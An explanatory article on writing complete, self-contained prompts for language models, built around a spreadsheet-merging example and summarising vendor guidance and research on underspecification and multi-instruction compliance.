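# Complete, self-contained prompts for language models, and the comparison with programming

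## What a self-contained prompt is and how a model reads a conversation

A prompt is the text that a person or program gives a language model to act on. The model is a computer system that learned from a very large body of text to continue a text piece by piece. Further training turned it into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Some people put everything a task needs into one prompt, while others start with a rough request and correct the answers as they come.

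Take a shop owner who attaches two files and types "merge these two customer spreadsheets and remove the duplicates". The model deletes only the rows that agree in every column, so a customer who changed her phone number still appears twice. The owner asks it to match on the email address instead. Now the customer appears once, with her old number. The owner asks for the newer row, gets it, and then notices that a married couple who share an email address have become one person. A fourth message puts that right. She could instead have written this at the start:

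> Merge these two customer spreadsheets into one. Treat two rows as the same customer only if the name and the email address both match. Where they do, keep the row with the later date in the "updated" column. List rows that share only an email address on a second sheet, so I can check them.

Both routes can produce the same file. The second takes one message, but to write it, the owner must already have thought of changed phone numbers and shared addresses.

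A requirement is a condition that an acceptable result must meet, whether or not the prompt states it. Is it better to settle the requirements before the model starts, or to find them by looking at its answers? If they should be settled first, how much should a person write down? The longer version looks a little like a computer program because it has conditions and a rule for choosing between rows. Is writing it a form of programming? The answers to all three questions depend partly on what a model receives when a user sends a message.

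### What the model receives

A model handles text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word, or sometimes a single character. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude, Anthropic's model, so the shop owner's first request is roughly 18 tokens. The context window is all the text that a model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the window holds a million tokens in most current Claude models and 200,000 in the rest. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* equates a million tokens to about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. What the model learned in training is outside the window. That may include a good deal about spreadsheets in general, but the model has no information about this shop's customers until someone puts it in the window.

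The context window usually begins with a system prompt from the company that runs the product. A University of Virginia glossary describes this as a hidden prompt that sets rules such as tone, role and safety limits for the whole conversation. The user's message comes next, followed by the model's reply, and the two together make one turn. An agent is a language model that uses tools to work through many steps, such as editing files, with little supervision. Its window also contains file contents and tool results.

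The model keeps no record of the conversation between turns. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who connect software to Claude, calls the service "stateless", meaning the software sends the full history every time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless" and tells developers to append the model's last output to the next request. So when the shop owner sends her second correction, the model receives the system prompt, her vague request, its first merge, her first correction, its second merge, and then the new message. Its earlier mistakes are part of what it reads, which matters for the losses researchers have measured when information arrives in pieces.

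The University of Cambridge's teaching page *Keeping track of information* shows what happens when a model receives a follow-up question without the conversation history. The script sends only "Can you tell more about point 1?", and the model responds with a request for more context and for clarification of which "point 1" the user means. The solution is to append the question to the stored history and send both. According to Anthropic's guide, a developer can also write the earlier replies in a transcript instead of using Claude's own, and the model continues from there.

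Both companies now also offer to store the transcript, so that the developer sends only the new message. The model still has to process the stored text, and OpenAI bills the earlier tokens again as input at every turn.

The transcript may also differ from the original conversation. When a long conversation nears the limit of the context window, many applications have the model summarise it and replace the original with the summary. Anthropic calls this compaction and warns that it may drop details. Some products also insert notes from earlier conversations before the user's first message. As a result, the model may no longer have the exact wording of a requirement the user stated earlier, and it may receive different input from two users who type the same sentence.

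The same input can also produce different outputs. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and the software draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Anthropic cautions that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at a temperature of zero. One good answer is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is sound, because the model might fill a gap in the prompt differently on a second run.

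### Self-contained, complete, precise, long

Advice to write "detailed" prompts tends to run together four properties that are separable.

A prompt is self-contained if a reader can understand it without earlier messages or knowledge that the reader lacks. The shop owner's first request, with both files attached, was self-contained, although it was short, inexact and, as her three corrections showed, incomplete. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests giving the prompt to a colleague who has little context and asking them to follow it, because whatever confuses the colleague will confuse Claude. This is a good way to catch missing context, but it would not have helped the shop owner much, because a colleague could have understood her request and still turned the married couple into one customer.

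A prompt is complete for a given model if every likely way of following it produces an acceptable result. A complete prompt can be short and inexact. For example, someone who has received five suggested names for a grey cat might reply "a few more like those". The message can't be understood without the earlier conversation, and it is vague about the number and style of names, but almost any answer would be acceptable.

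A precise prompt gives exact names, values and conditions. "Sort it by column F, highest first, and keep the top 200 rows" is precise, but it is not self-contained, because "it" refers to something in an earlier message. The prompt is also incomplete if the user needs the remaining rows later, because the model may delete them or move them to another sheet.

A long prompt may have none of the other properties, as when someone forwards three pages of emails and ends with "please sort this out the way we agreed on the phone." Extra length can also make the results worse. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* warns that instruction files written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for this model and can lower the quality of its work.

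Completeness is the hardest of the four to judge, because nobody can determine it from the prompt's text alone. It depends first on the task. "Suggest a name for a grey cat" is complete for a family that would enjoy any reasonable answer, but not for a breeder whose registry accepts only names that begin with M this year.

Whether a prompt is complete also depends on the model's defaults, meaning what the model does about matters the prompt doesn't cover. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026), by the engineer Thariq Shihipar, describes the model as deciding on "its best guess of what I want" at such points. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes a model that takes prompts literally and does not extend an instruction from one item to the next, so a user who wants the same formatting in every section has to write "every section". Claude Fable 5, by contrast, occasionally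 does unrequested things, such as drafting an email, and Anthropic advises users to state what it should leave alone. The same prompt may therefore be complete for one of these models but not for the other.

Those are a vendor's descriptions of its own products, but measurements are consistent with them. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) checked how often models met plausible requirements that the prompts did not mention. When they replaced the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to make its output easy to skim. If a developer had relied on that default, a sufficient prompt would have become insufficient with the same wording.

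Yang and colleagues call the underlying fault underspecification. The prompt omits a requirement that matters, so conflicting results can all fit it. Their example is a travel assistant whose prompt covers tone, budget and personal interests but doesn't mention visas. A reply to a traveller going to China may or may not include the entry rules, and it follows the prompt either way.

Ambiguity is a different fault, in which the wording has more than one reading. "Can you suggest some changes to improve this function?" may be a request for a list of ideas or a polite request for the edits themselves, and Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes supplies only the ideas when the user wanted the edits. Careful rereading can expose an ambiguity because the words are on the page, but it helps much less with underspecification, because the author has to think of a missing detail such as the visa before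 she can notice that it is missing.

### Two ways in which a prompt resembles a program

Suppose the shop owner has to merge new files every month. She could save her prompt and have the model merge the files each time, or she could have the model write a short program in a language such as Python and run that every month. People compare prompts with programs in both cases, but the comparison means something different in each. When the model merges the files itself, chance affects the work every month, whereas chance affects the program only while the model is writing it. The program then gives the same result for the same files, including the same mistakes, until somebody changes the code, and she can test it before relying on it.

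*Prompts Are Programs Too!* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 20 developers. It uses the term "prompt program" only for a prompt that accepts variable inputs and that a model executes inside a piece of software. One example is a video-meeting feature that takes a transcript and a participant's name and returns that person's tasks and deadlines. The definition excludes a single conversation in which someone gets help with one particular error message. It also excludes the owner's one-off merge, however carefully she words it. Her monthly prompt comes closer, and it would qualify once an application sent it with each new pair of files.

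In practice such a prompt is often a fixed text with blanks. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompts in open-source software, reproduces one that asks for the link to a reputable web page containing a certain data set. The software fills in the query and the search results each time it uses the prompt. OpenAI compares the developer's standing instructions to a function in programming, a piece of code defined once and used many times, and the user's messages to the function's arguments, the inputs that change with each use.

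When a model writes code that people will keep, the prompt serves as a specification, a description of what the program must do. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) contrasts the request "Add photo sharing to my app" with a version that states the allowed file types, a 10 MB limit, where photos are stored, who may delete them and what size the app should shrink them to. Given only the short request, the model has to make all of these choices itself, and the user may not notice them in the code for some time.

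In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, a software engineer's review of three tools, Böckeler (2025) found that some teams write a specification for a single task, some keep it for later changes, and a few aim to make it the only file that humans edit, with the model regenerating the code whenever the text changes. But when Böckeler generated code several times from one specification, the results differed, and she had to make the text more and more specific to get repeatable code. *The Specification Paradox (2026)* points out that a team could once tolerate outdated documentation because the code showed what the system did, whereas an outdated specification now passes its errors into new code.

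The strictest version of the idea replaces ordinary language with a formal one, which has fixed rules for which texts are allowed and what each means. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) presents such a language, in which the programmer writes only conditions on the result. To specify the largest number in a non-empty list, she writes that the result is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. A model then writes the code, a proof that the code meets the conditions, and a proof that no other output could meet them for the same input. A separate program checks both proofs. The paper calls the requirement that only one output be possible "unambiguity", but it demands much more than wording with a single reading. It is closer to completeness, though stricter, because a Djinnlang function must allow exactly one output for each valid input, whereas a complete prompt for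 cat names can have a thousand good answers.

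## How to write a prompt that needs no follow-up

*Best practices*, OpenAI's guide to its coding agent Codex, recommends that a prompt state the goal, the context, the constraints, and what must be true before the task is done. A more detailed list makes it easier to see which error each part prevents, though few prompts need every part.

### What each part prevents

If a prompt doesn't say what the result is for, the model can obey a rule but miss the reason for it. For a prompt that forbids ellipses, for example, Anthropic recommends adding that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce them. That explanation also gives the model a reason to avoid other things that sound wrong when read aloud, such as tables. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suggests stating the larger task, who it is for and what the result will let them do before making the request.

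A prompt that leaves out background, meaning what a competent stranger wouldn't know, tends to produce a generic answer. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to the company's Gemini models, gives the example of a user whose wifi is down and whose router has a slowly blinking yellow light. The model's first answer is a general list that begins with restarting the router and modem. When the user pastes in the router's troubleshooting guide, the answer is to check the Ethernet cable and make sure both devices are on.

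The prompt should also list the inputs, give their locations, and specify which one takes precedence if they conflict. Otherwise the model may use last year's price list because it was in the same folder as the current one. When the prompt itself contains long documents, Anthropic and Google advise putting them first and the question after them. They also recommend putting labelled tags around each kind of material, so the model doesn't treat a sentence in a pasted email as an instruction.

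Constraints are conditions that the task alone doesn't imply, such as a word limit or a ban on customers' names. The Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar warns that if a prompt is too vague, Claude will often fall back on industry best practice, which may not suit the task.

An acceptance criterion is a stated check for whether a result is good enough. It prevents the model from stopping too early. According to Anthropic, Claude stops when the work looks done, and without a check it can run, the user has to find every mistake. For code, the check might be a set of tests or a screenshot to compare with a design. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that Codex has a "Goal mode", which uses the same text as the starting prompt and the test of completion.

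A criterion is different from an instruction to double-check. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* advises users to delete such instructions, because this model checks its work anyway and the reminders only add cost. But the model can't work out that an invoice total has to match last month's bank statement.

Specifying the output format helps prevent a correct answer in an unusable form. When Google asked a model which of four categories *The Odyssey* belongs to, the model chose mythology and added an explanation. The explanation is fine for a reader but awkward for software that expects one word. Google fixed this by rewriting the request as a multiple-choice question.

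Examples help with patterns that are tedious to put into words. When Google had a model turn restaurant orders into structured data, the model listed every item on the menu, including those with a quantity of zero. Adding one sample order without the zeros stopped this. A model may also copy an accidental feature of the examples, so Anthropic recommends varying them and including unusual cases.

A prompt that limits what the model may change protects things outside the result, such as the original files. Claude Opus 5 can also add steps nobody requested, so Anthropic suggests telling it to deliver what the user asked for at the intended scope.

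Finally, the prompt can cover what to do when something is unclear. Otherwise the model may guess without telling the user, or stop and wait for a reply when the user is away. In its sample wording for Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model to make routine decisions itself and to ask only when different readings would lead to materially different work. For long unattended jobs, Shihipar at Anthropic tells the agent to choose the conservative option, record it under "Deviations" and continue.

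### Finding what is missing

The shop owner can follow a list of parts and still forget that some email addresses are blank. She needs a way to find the blanks before she sends the prompt to the model.

Giving the draft to a colleague works best if the colleague has to produce something. If the owner only asks whether the prompt is clear, the colleague may well say yes. If she instead hands over ten customer rows to merge by hand, the colleague will reach a row with no email address and have to decide what to do with it. The test also works only if the colleague doesn't know too much, because someone who works in the shop knows that the Reeds are two people and will keep their rows separate without noticing that the prompt doesn't say so.

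The owner can also ask the model to list the decisions that the draft leaves open. This takes little effort, and the model has probably learned a lot about how customer lists go wrong. Shihipar calls one version of this request a "blind spot pass". He tells Claude what he does and doesn't know about a subject and asks what he has failed to consider. Before a large job, he also asks for a plan that puts the decisions he is most likely to change first and the mechanical work last.

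A model asked to find gaps in a prompt may still miss one if it has a strong default. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Peng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a customised Connect4 game that should use Xs and Os. A model may draw the usual circles without flagging the choice as a gap. It may also return a long list of trivial questions. Anthropic warns that a model told to find gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the owner should ask only about decisions that would change the result.

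A model can interview the user and then write the specification. For larger software features, Anthropic recommends starting with a short description, having Claude ask about edge cases and trade-offs, and giving the finished specification to a new session. The new session then has the decisions without the discussion that led to them. OpenAI gives similar advice to people who have only a rough idea, and suggests telling Codex to challenge their assumptions. Shihipar asks the model to pose one question at a time and prioritize questions whose answers would change the design.

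An interview is good for drawing out what a person knows but hasn't thought to mention, but not what she doesn't know, such as how the till software writes its dates. It also works badly for preferences that people recognise only when they see them. For a dashboard, Shihipar would rather see four very different designs and react to them. If existing code already behaves as he wants, he points the model to it. He still expects some problems to appear only once the work has started.

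The last method is to turn a conversation that went wrong into a single prompt. The user rewrites each correction as a rule, leaves out the failed attempts, and sends the result in a new conversation. Anthropic recommends this after two failed corrections of the same issue. It claims that a clean session with a better prompt "almost always outperforms" a long one full of corrections, but offers no figures. OpenAI says that staying in the same Codex thread is often better for the same problem, because the thread preserves the earlier reasoning. Both can be right, since a thread that is going well has more worth keeping than one in which two corrections have failed.

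A rebuilt prompt covers only the mistakes that somebody noticed. The shop owner's longer prompt, which asks for a match on both name and email address, deals with the problems she ran into. But if two customers are called John Smith and neither has given an email address, their names match and so do their empty email cells, so the model could treat them as one person and delete a row.

### The spreadsheet prompt in full

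Suppose the owner uses the merged list to phone customers when their orders arrive. One file comes from the till and the other from her website, and both have columns for name, email address, phone number and date of last update. A leftover duplicate means one extra call, but a customer missing from the list never hears about their order. So when the model can't tell whether two rows are the same customer, it should keep both. She still has several decisions to make.

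| Open decision | What could go wrong | Her rule |
|---|---|---|
| What makes two rows the same customer? | A shared email address merges a couple, or a capital letter keeps one person's rows apart. | Name and email address must both match, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. |
| What about blank email addresses? | Two John Smiths become one. | A blank cell matches nothing. |
| Which row wins? | An old phone number survives. | The row with the latest date wins. |
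| How should the model read the dates? | 04/05/2026 is 4 May in one file and 5 April in the other. | The prompt gives each file's date format. |
| What if the phone numbers conflict? | The newer number may be wrong, or the newer row may have no number at all. | Use the newest number and keep the older row on another sheet. |
| What if the dates tie or one is missing? | The model picks a row arbitrarily. | If the phone numbers differ, keep every row and mark them for checking. |
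| What if someone changed her email address? | She appears twice, and nobody notices. | Keep both rows and mark them for checking. |
| What should the model report? | Rows vanish without a trace. | List every removed row and count the rows on each sheet. |

With those decisions made, the prompt is mostly a matter of writing them down:

> I phone customers when their orders arrive, and I need one list of them from the two attached files. A leftover duplicate means one extra call for me, but a customer who is missing from the list won't hear about her order. If in doubt, keep both rows.
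>
> The file till.xlsx comes from the shop and webshop.xlsx from the website. Both have the columns Name, Email, Phone and Updated. Dates in till.xlsx are day/month/year, and dates in webshop.xlsx are month/day/year. Leave both files as they are. Put the result in a new file, customers.xlsx, with sheets called Customers, Removed and Check.
>
> 1. Treat two rows as the same customer only if the name and the email address both match. Ignore capital letters and extra spaces. A blank cell never matches anything.
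> 2. Keep the customer's row with the latest date on Customers. Move her other rows to Removed and add the name of the file each one came from.
> 3. If the row you keep has no phone number, copy in the newest number from her other rows.
> 4. As an exception, keep all of a customer's rows on Customers and copy them to Check if they have different phone numbers and either the latest date is tied or any date is missing.
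> 5. Copy any rows left on Customers to Check if they share an email address but not a name, or a name and phone number but not an email address.
> 6. Don't correct or reformat names, email addresses or phone numbers. Keep any zero at the start of a phone number.
>
> For example, suppose Anna Lee has the same email address in both files. Her number is 01632 960001 in a row from 2 March 2026 and 01632 960002 in a row from 9 May 2026. Customers should have only the May row, and the March row should be on Removed.
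>
> Before you finish, check that Customers and Removed together have as many rows as the two original files, not counting headings. Tell me how many rows are on each sheet.
>
> If these rules don't settle a case, keep the rows on Customers, copy them to Check with a short reason, and carry on. Ask me only if you can't open a file or a column is missing.

The row count can reveal lost or duplicated rows. If the till file has 412 rows, the website file has 305 and the model leaves 640 on Customers, there must be 77 on Removed. A correct total doesn't prove that the model removed the right rows, so the owner also wants to see the removed rows.

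The prompt still has some gaps. For example, a customer who changes her surname and email address at the same time will keep two rows, because no rule connects them. That is acceptable here, since the owner would make only one extra call. If the owner were counting customers for a tax return, the same prompt would be incomplete.

Writing all this takes longer than sending four short messages, so it makes more sense if she merges new files every month or wants to leave the model to work while she serves customers. Even then, a small trial is sensible. For jobs that cover many files, Anthropic recommends running the prompt on the first two or three and correcting it before running the full set.

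### Briefs for other agents

Models now write prompts of this kind themselves when they hand parts of a large job to subagents. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* defines a subagent as a separate instance of Claude that completes one part of a job and reports back. The subagent has its own context window and normally starts without the user's conversation.

If the owner's agent writes "tidy the phone numbers the way she asked", the subagent cannot find out what she asked for. A usable brief includes the file name, the column, instructions to keep zeros at the start and leave other columns unchanged, and a description of what to send back.

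The programmer Willison (2026) published a note that his coding agent had saved about when to delegate. Under it, cheaper models write most of the code, each from "a self-contained prompt", while the main model handles design and other matters of judgement and reviews the result before accepting it. The review is useful because the main model still has the conversation and can catch a requirement that was left out of the prompt. Anthropic evidently expects such omissions, since it tells the main agent, in its sample instructions for Claude Fable 5, to intervene when a subagent lacks relevant context.

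People sometimes have to read these briefs too, for instance to find out why a subagent changed the wrong file. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* acknowledges that messages between agents may contain grammar or spacing errors, and offers an instruction reminding the model that a human may read them.

A brief can also leave things out on purpose. When one agent reviews another's code, Anthropic recommends giving the reviewer the changes and the criteria but not the reasoning behind the changes, so that it judges the work itself. The brief should name the work, the plan to compare it with, and what counts as a problem. With these, it is self-contained even without most of the earlier conversation.

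### Where the laboratories' advice differs

Anthropic makes the clearest case for putting everything in the first message. Its *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026) recommends including the intent, constraints, acceptance criteria and relevant file locations in the first turn. It also recommends sending questions in batches, because the model does extra reasoning after every user turn. Anthropic warns that revealing an ambiguous task bit by bit tends to waste tokens and sometimes lowers quality. For the later Opus 5, it similarly advises giving the model the complete specification and leaving it to run.

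Anthropic is less strict in its general guide to Claude Code, its coding agent. It says that correcting Claude quickly usually leads to better solutions sooner. It also recommends vague prompts for exploration, since "what would you improve in this file?" may reveal something the user wouldn't have thought to ask about. The advice to specify everything first therefore suits a user who already knows what she wants and doesn't plan to watch Claude work.

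OpenAI says users can often give Codex a hard problem with little preparation and still get a strong result, although clear prompts make the results more reliable in large codebases and when the stakes are high. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI is more concerned about the model stopping to ask questions. It reports that Astra is more likely to ask for clarification where earlier models would have made assumptions. Its sample instructions tell the model to infer the user's intent, continue with reversible work, and finish everything it already has permission to do before requesting approval, so that the user has something concrete to approve, such as a website that is ready to publish.

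OpenAI also warns that Astra may pause when stored instruction files are unclear or conflict, and recommends stating that the user's own instructions take priority. A prompt for Astra may therefore need more detail about what the model is allowed to do than about the result.

Google puts more weight on trying things out. Its *Thinking prompting guide* recommends starting with a simple prompt and general instructions, then observing how the model approaches the task. In another guide, Google describes prompt engineering as "a test-driven and iterative process". Google still asks for precision, telling users of Gemini 3, now an older generation of models, to state the goal concisely and explain any ambiguous terms. It also recommends specifying when an agent may make assumptions and when it must stop and ask.

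The companies' advice about examples also conflicts. Google advises users to always include a few, and Anthropic calls them one of the most reliable ways to control format and tone. But the programmer Willison, in notes from a talk with the Claude Code team, records that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. The team had recently cut Claude Code's system prompt by 80%. A system prompt applies to every user's task, so an example there may push the model towards a pattern that doesn't fit. The Anna Lee example applies only to the owner's own list, and the owner can check whether it fits.

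Nearly all of this advice comes without published data. Google says its long instruction template for agents improved benchmark results when researchers tested it, but gives no figures with the template. The companies have seen far more prompts than any outside researcher, so their recommendations are worth trying. But they don't show how much better the owner's long prompt would do than a short one, and they change as the models change.

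### A trial of teaching people to state requirements

Ma and colleagues experimentally tested a narrower question, whether people can learn to write down what they need. They compared training in stating requirements with ordinary prompt-engineering instruction. Their main experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o, an older model, so its scores are weak evidence about current models.

The researchers recruited 32 people with little or no background in language technology and randomly assigned them to two groups. They excluded two who disengaged, leaving 15 in each group. Participants first had 20 minutes to write two prompts that would reproduce existing software, one for a game (tic-tac-toe or Connect4) and one for a chat assistant (for planning trips or outlining texts). They had to work out the requirements by playing the game and reading sample chats. After 40 minutes of training, they did the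 same with the other game and the other assistant.

During training, both groups worked on a Tetris game and an email proofreader. The requirements group told a tutoring chatbot what each program should do, and the chatbot pointed out omissions and errors. If someone reversed the dimensions of the board, the chatbot suggested checking them again. When a game requirement was vague, the system could show a program that followed it in an unintended way. For example, "Use keys to move pieces" could produce a Tetris game in which the pieces moved upwards. The comparison group watched a 20-minute video about prompting and then practised with ChatGPT.

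Half of each participant's score was the share of reference requirements that the prompt stated correctly. The other half was the share of desired features that appeared when GPT-4o followed the prompt. The researchers graded the results by hand.

The requirements group improved from 21.9% to 40.9%, while the comparison group started at 24.8% and gained only 0.7 percentage points. Half of the score measures exactly what the training taught, so the improvement in GPT-4o's output alone is more useful. It was 12.7 points for the requirements group. After training, participants in that group left out 3.2 requirements on average, down from 5.6, but made slightly more incorrect statements, 0.7 instead of 0.5.

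The researchers also tried a tool that automatically rewrites prompts. It gave the comparison group a gain of 7.3 points, well short of the 19.1 points from requirements training. The tool could supply a routine requirement, such as a message for a tied game, but in 51 opportunities it never added the instruction to cross out the winning cells, which was specific to that version of the game. When the researchers ran the same prompts on o3-mini, a newer model at the time, the requirements group gained 23 points and the comparison group gained 2. The newer model followed instructions better, which made the stated requirements more useful, but it still couldn't reliably supply the missing ones.

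With only 15 people in each group, the exact size of the difference is uncertain. Besides having lessons on different subjects, one group received feedback based on the correct answers, while the other had to interpret whatever ChatGPT produced, so the feedback may account for much of the gain. The participants were also describing software that already existed, whereas the shop owner has no finished list to copy and has to decide what should happen to the two John Smiths before anyone has merged them.

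## What happens when a prompt says too little or too much

The shop owner's long prompt answers eight questions about her customer lists but leaves many others open, such as the order of the columns. A model will probably handle those sensibly anyway. But she doesn't know which requirements a model meets by default, so she can't tell which ones to leave out. She can't safely write everything down either, because extra instructions can do harm.

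### What models do about unstated requirements

To measure these defaults, Yang and colleagues collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They took some from published prompts and got others from GPT-4o by asking it how each task might go wrong and showing it the output of smaller models. Three people then reviewed the list, and a requirement stayed if at least one of them considered it important.

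In the main comparison, each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection so that every requirement appeared equally often, which let them compare a model's behaviour with and without the same instruction. Short programs checked some requirements, and a language model, whose judgments matched those of human reviewers 95.6% of the time, checked the others. They tested GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, all of which are old by now.

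Omitting a requirement lowered compliance by 22.6% on average, and by 93.1% in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, the models still met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of their answers.

That average combines very different figures for different kinds of requirement. For format requirements, such as starting with a short summary or avoiding special characters, the figure was 70.7%. Yang and colleagues think these requirements are so common that training has built them in. For conditional requirements, which apply only in certain circumstances, it was 22.9%. For example, a travel assistant that should warn about bad weather has to notice that a trip falls in the rainy season, even though the prompt doesn't tell it to check.

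Developers don't seem to be good at telling which instructions they need. The models reliably met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told to, so much of the text in those prompts may be redundant.

The defaults were also unstable. When other parts of the prompt changed, compliance with an unstated requirement varied more than twice as much as compliance with a stated one. In a further check that controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9% for unstated requirements and 0.8% for stated ones. Adding a sentence about tone could therefore change whether the travel assistant mentions visas.

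New model versions had a similar effect. The researchers compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. Most updates left compliance with a requirement the same or improved it, but it fell in 22.9% of cases. Compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o update made output harder to skim and made the model 14% less likely to mention customer support.

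### One answer or ten thousand

Someone planning a single trip to China can often reasonably leave details out of her prompt. She will read the itinerary herself, and if it doesn't mention visas, she can ask about them, provided she knows that she may need one. A default that works 98% of the time will probably work for her, and a change to the model next month won't matter, because she will never send the prompt again.

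If a developer's travel assistant answers 10,000 people a month, the same 98% default produces 200 bad answers, most of which the developer won't read. Conditional requirements are worse, because the failures are hard to find by sampling. Suppose 5% of the travellers need a visa and the assistant tells only half of them. Then 250 people a month don't get the warning, but a developer who reads 20 random answers has about a 60% chance of seeing none of these failures.

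The developer also has to repeat the check after each change to the prompt or the model, which is one obstacle to treating a prompt as a program. Yang and colleagues recommend testing every known requirement, including those the prompt leaves out.

### Why easy instructions are hard to follow together

Stating every requirement in a prompt can make models follow each one less reliably. Yang and colleagues tested prompts that stated 1, 5, 10 or 19 requirements. When a requirement stood alone, the models followed it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 together, the average was 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3. Compliance with some requirements fell much further. On GPT-4o, it fell by 81.3% for "use analogies and examples", although the researchers saw no obvious conflict with the rest of the prompt.

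These are averages for single instructions, and the chance of following every instruction in a prompt is much lower. Suppose a model follows each of *n* instructions with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it follows all of them is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, this is about 0.67, so about a third of answers break at least one instruction, even though the model fails on each one only once in 50 attempts. To follow all 20 in 95% of answers, it could fail on each instruction only about once in 390 attempts.

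The formula assumes that *p* stays the same as the list grows and that failures are independent. If the failures in this example always occurred together, the model would get all 20 instructions right 98% of the time, and if they never coincided, only 60% of the time.

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025), in *When Instructions Multiply*, tested the two assumptions separately. They gave models writing tasks with up to ten compatible instructions, such as including a keyword or using bullet points, and a program checked the results. They first predicted the share of fully correct answers by multiplying the success rates each instruction had when given alone. At ten instructions, this prediction was off by 34 percentage points on average. When they instead multiplied the success rates each instruction had alongside nine others, the prediction was off by only 2 points.

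Independence was therefore a good approximation in this test, but a constant *p* was not. In an extreme case from a coding test in the same study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its lines of code within a length limit 97% of the time when that was the only instruction, but only 2% of the time when there were five others.

Newer models show the same decline with longer lists. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, had five models write short essays with 10 to 160 instructions. Five instructions were always present, including a word-count range, a fixed closing sentence and a set number of paragraphs. The rest required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of the two strongest models' essays that followed every instruction. The predictions assume that the success rate per instruction stays at the level implied by the result for ten instructions.

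| Instructions | Claude Sonnet 5 | Prediction from *p*ⁿ | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prediction from *p*ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | starting point | 91.9% | starting point |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 82.5% | 84.5% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 31.2% | 71.3% |
| 80 | 0.0% | 59.9% | 1.9% | 50.9% |

If failures were independent, Sonnet 5's failure rate per instruction would have to rise from 0.6% at ten instructions to 3.5% at 40 to produce these results. The harder instructions make up half the list at ten but only an eighth at 40, so the average instruction gets easier while the results get worse. Part of the decline may come from the task itself, since a long list of required words is harder to fit into a short essay.

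Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured whether failures to follow different instructions coincide. The experiment tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on prompts combining up to 12 instructions from a pool of 36. One prompt asks for an essay on renewable energy with exactly three paragraphs, no letter "e" and no word longer than eight letters. On a scale where 0 means two failures are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together, the average for pairs of instructions was 0.067. Each added instruction cut the average success rate on each individual instruction to 92.2% of its previous level.

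But the pooled figures don't fit *p*ⁿ. With eight instructions, the models followed each one about 41% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If every model had followed each instruction independently 41% of the time, all eight would have been followed less than 0.1% of the time. Part of the difference comes from averaging over 15 unequal models, because the strongest ones supply most of the fully correct answers. Failures also clustered more in some models than in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, followed 42.1% of instructions and followed all of them in 39.4% of prompts. Fewer than half of its answers put the final text between the required markers, so the checks may also have run on its working notes, which could make several instructions fail at once.

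Instructions no longer fail independently when several of them depend on the same fact. A conference version of the study also had models select items from pictures according to several conditions. Vasileva found a correlation of 0.89 between failures, mostly because a model that misread the picture got many conditions wrong together. Similarly, if the model given the shop owner's prompt reads the website's dates in the wrong order, it may keep the wrong row, phone number and entry on the Check sheet. A sentence in the prompt about the date format can prevent all three errors.

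### How many instructions are too many

How many instructions are too many depends on the model. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report that included between 10 and 500 specified words. When given 500 words to include, the best model included 68% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 were almost perfect up to about 150 words and then declined. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell steadily as the number of words grew, and GPT-4o's fell early.

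When the list was long, most errors were omissions. The models were more likely to include words near the start, especially when the list had 150 to 200 entries. Putting the most important instructions first might therefore help with a long list, although the advantage shrank beyond 300 entries.

Those limits were out of date within a year. Arize, a company that sells software for monitoring AI applications, repeated the test in May 2026. Its *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions in one year* (2026) reports that current models included all 500 words, so Arize had to extend the list. GPT-5.5 stayed at about 99% up to 5,000 words, apart from one dip. DeepSeek V4 Pro began omitting words at about 750 and missed nearly half of them at 2,000. At very high counts, GPT-5.5's output sometimes ended partway through the list with an explanation that the request was impractical.

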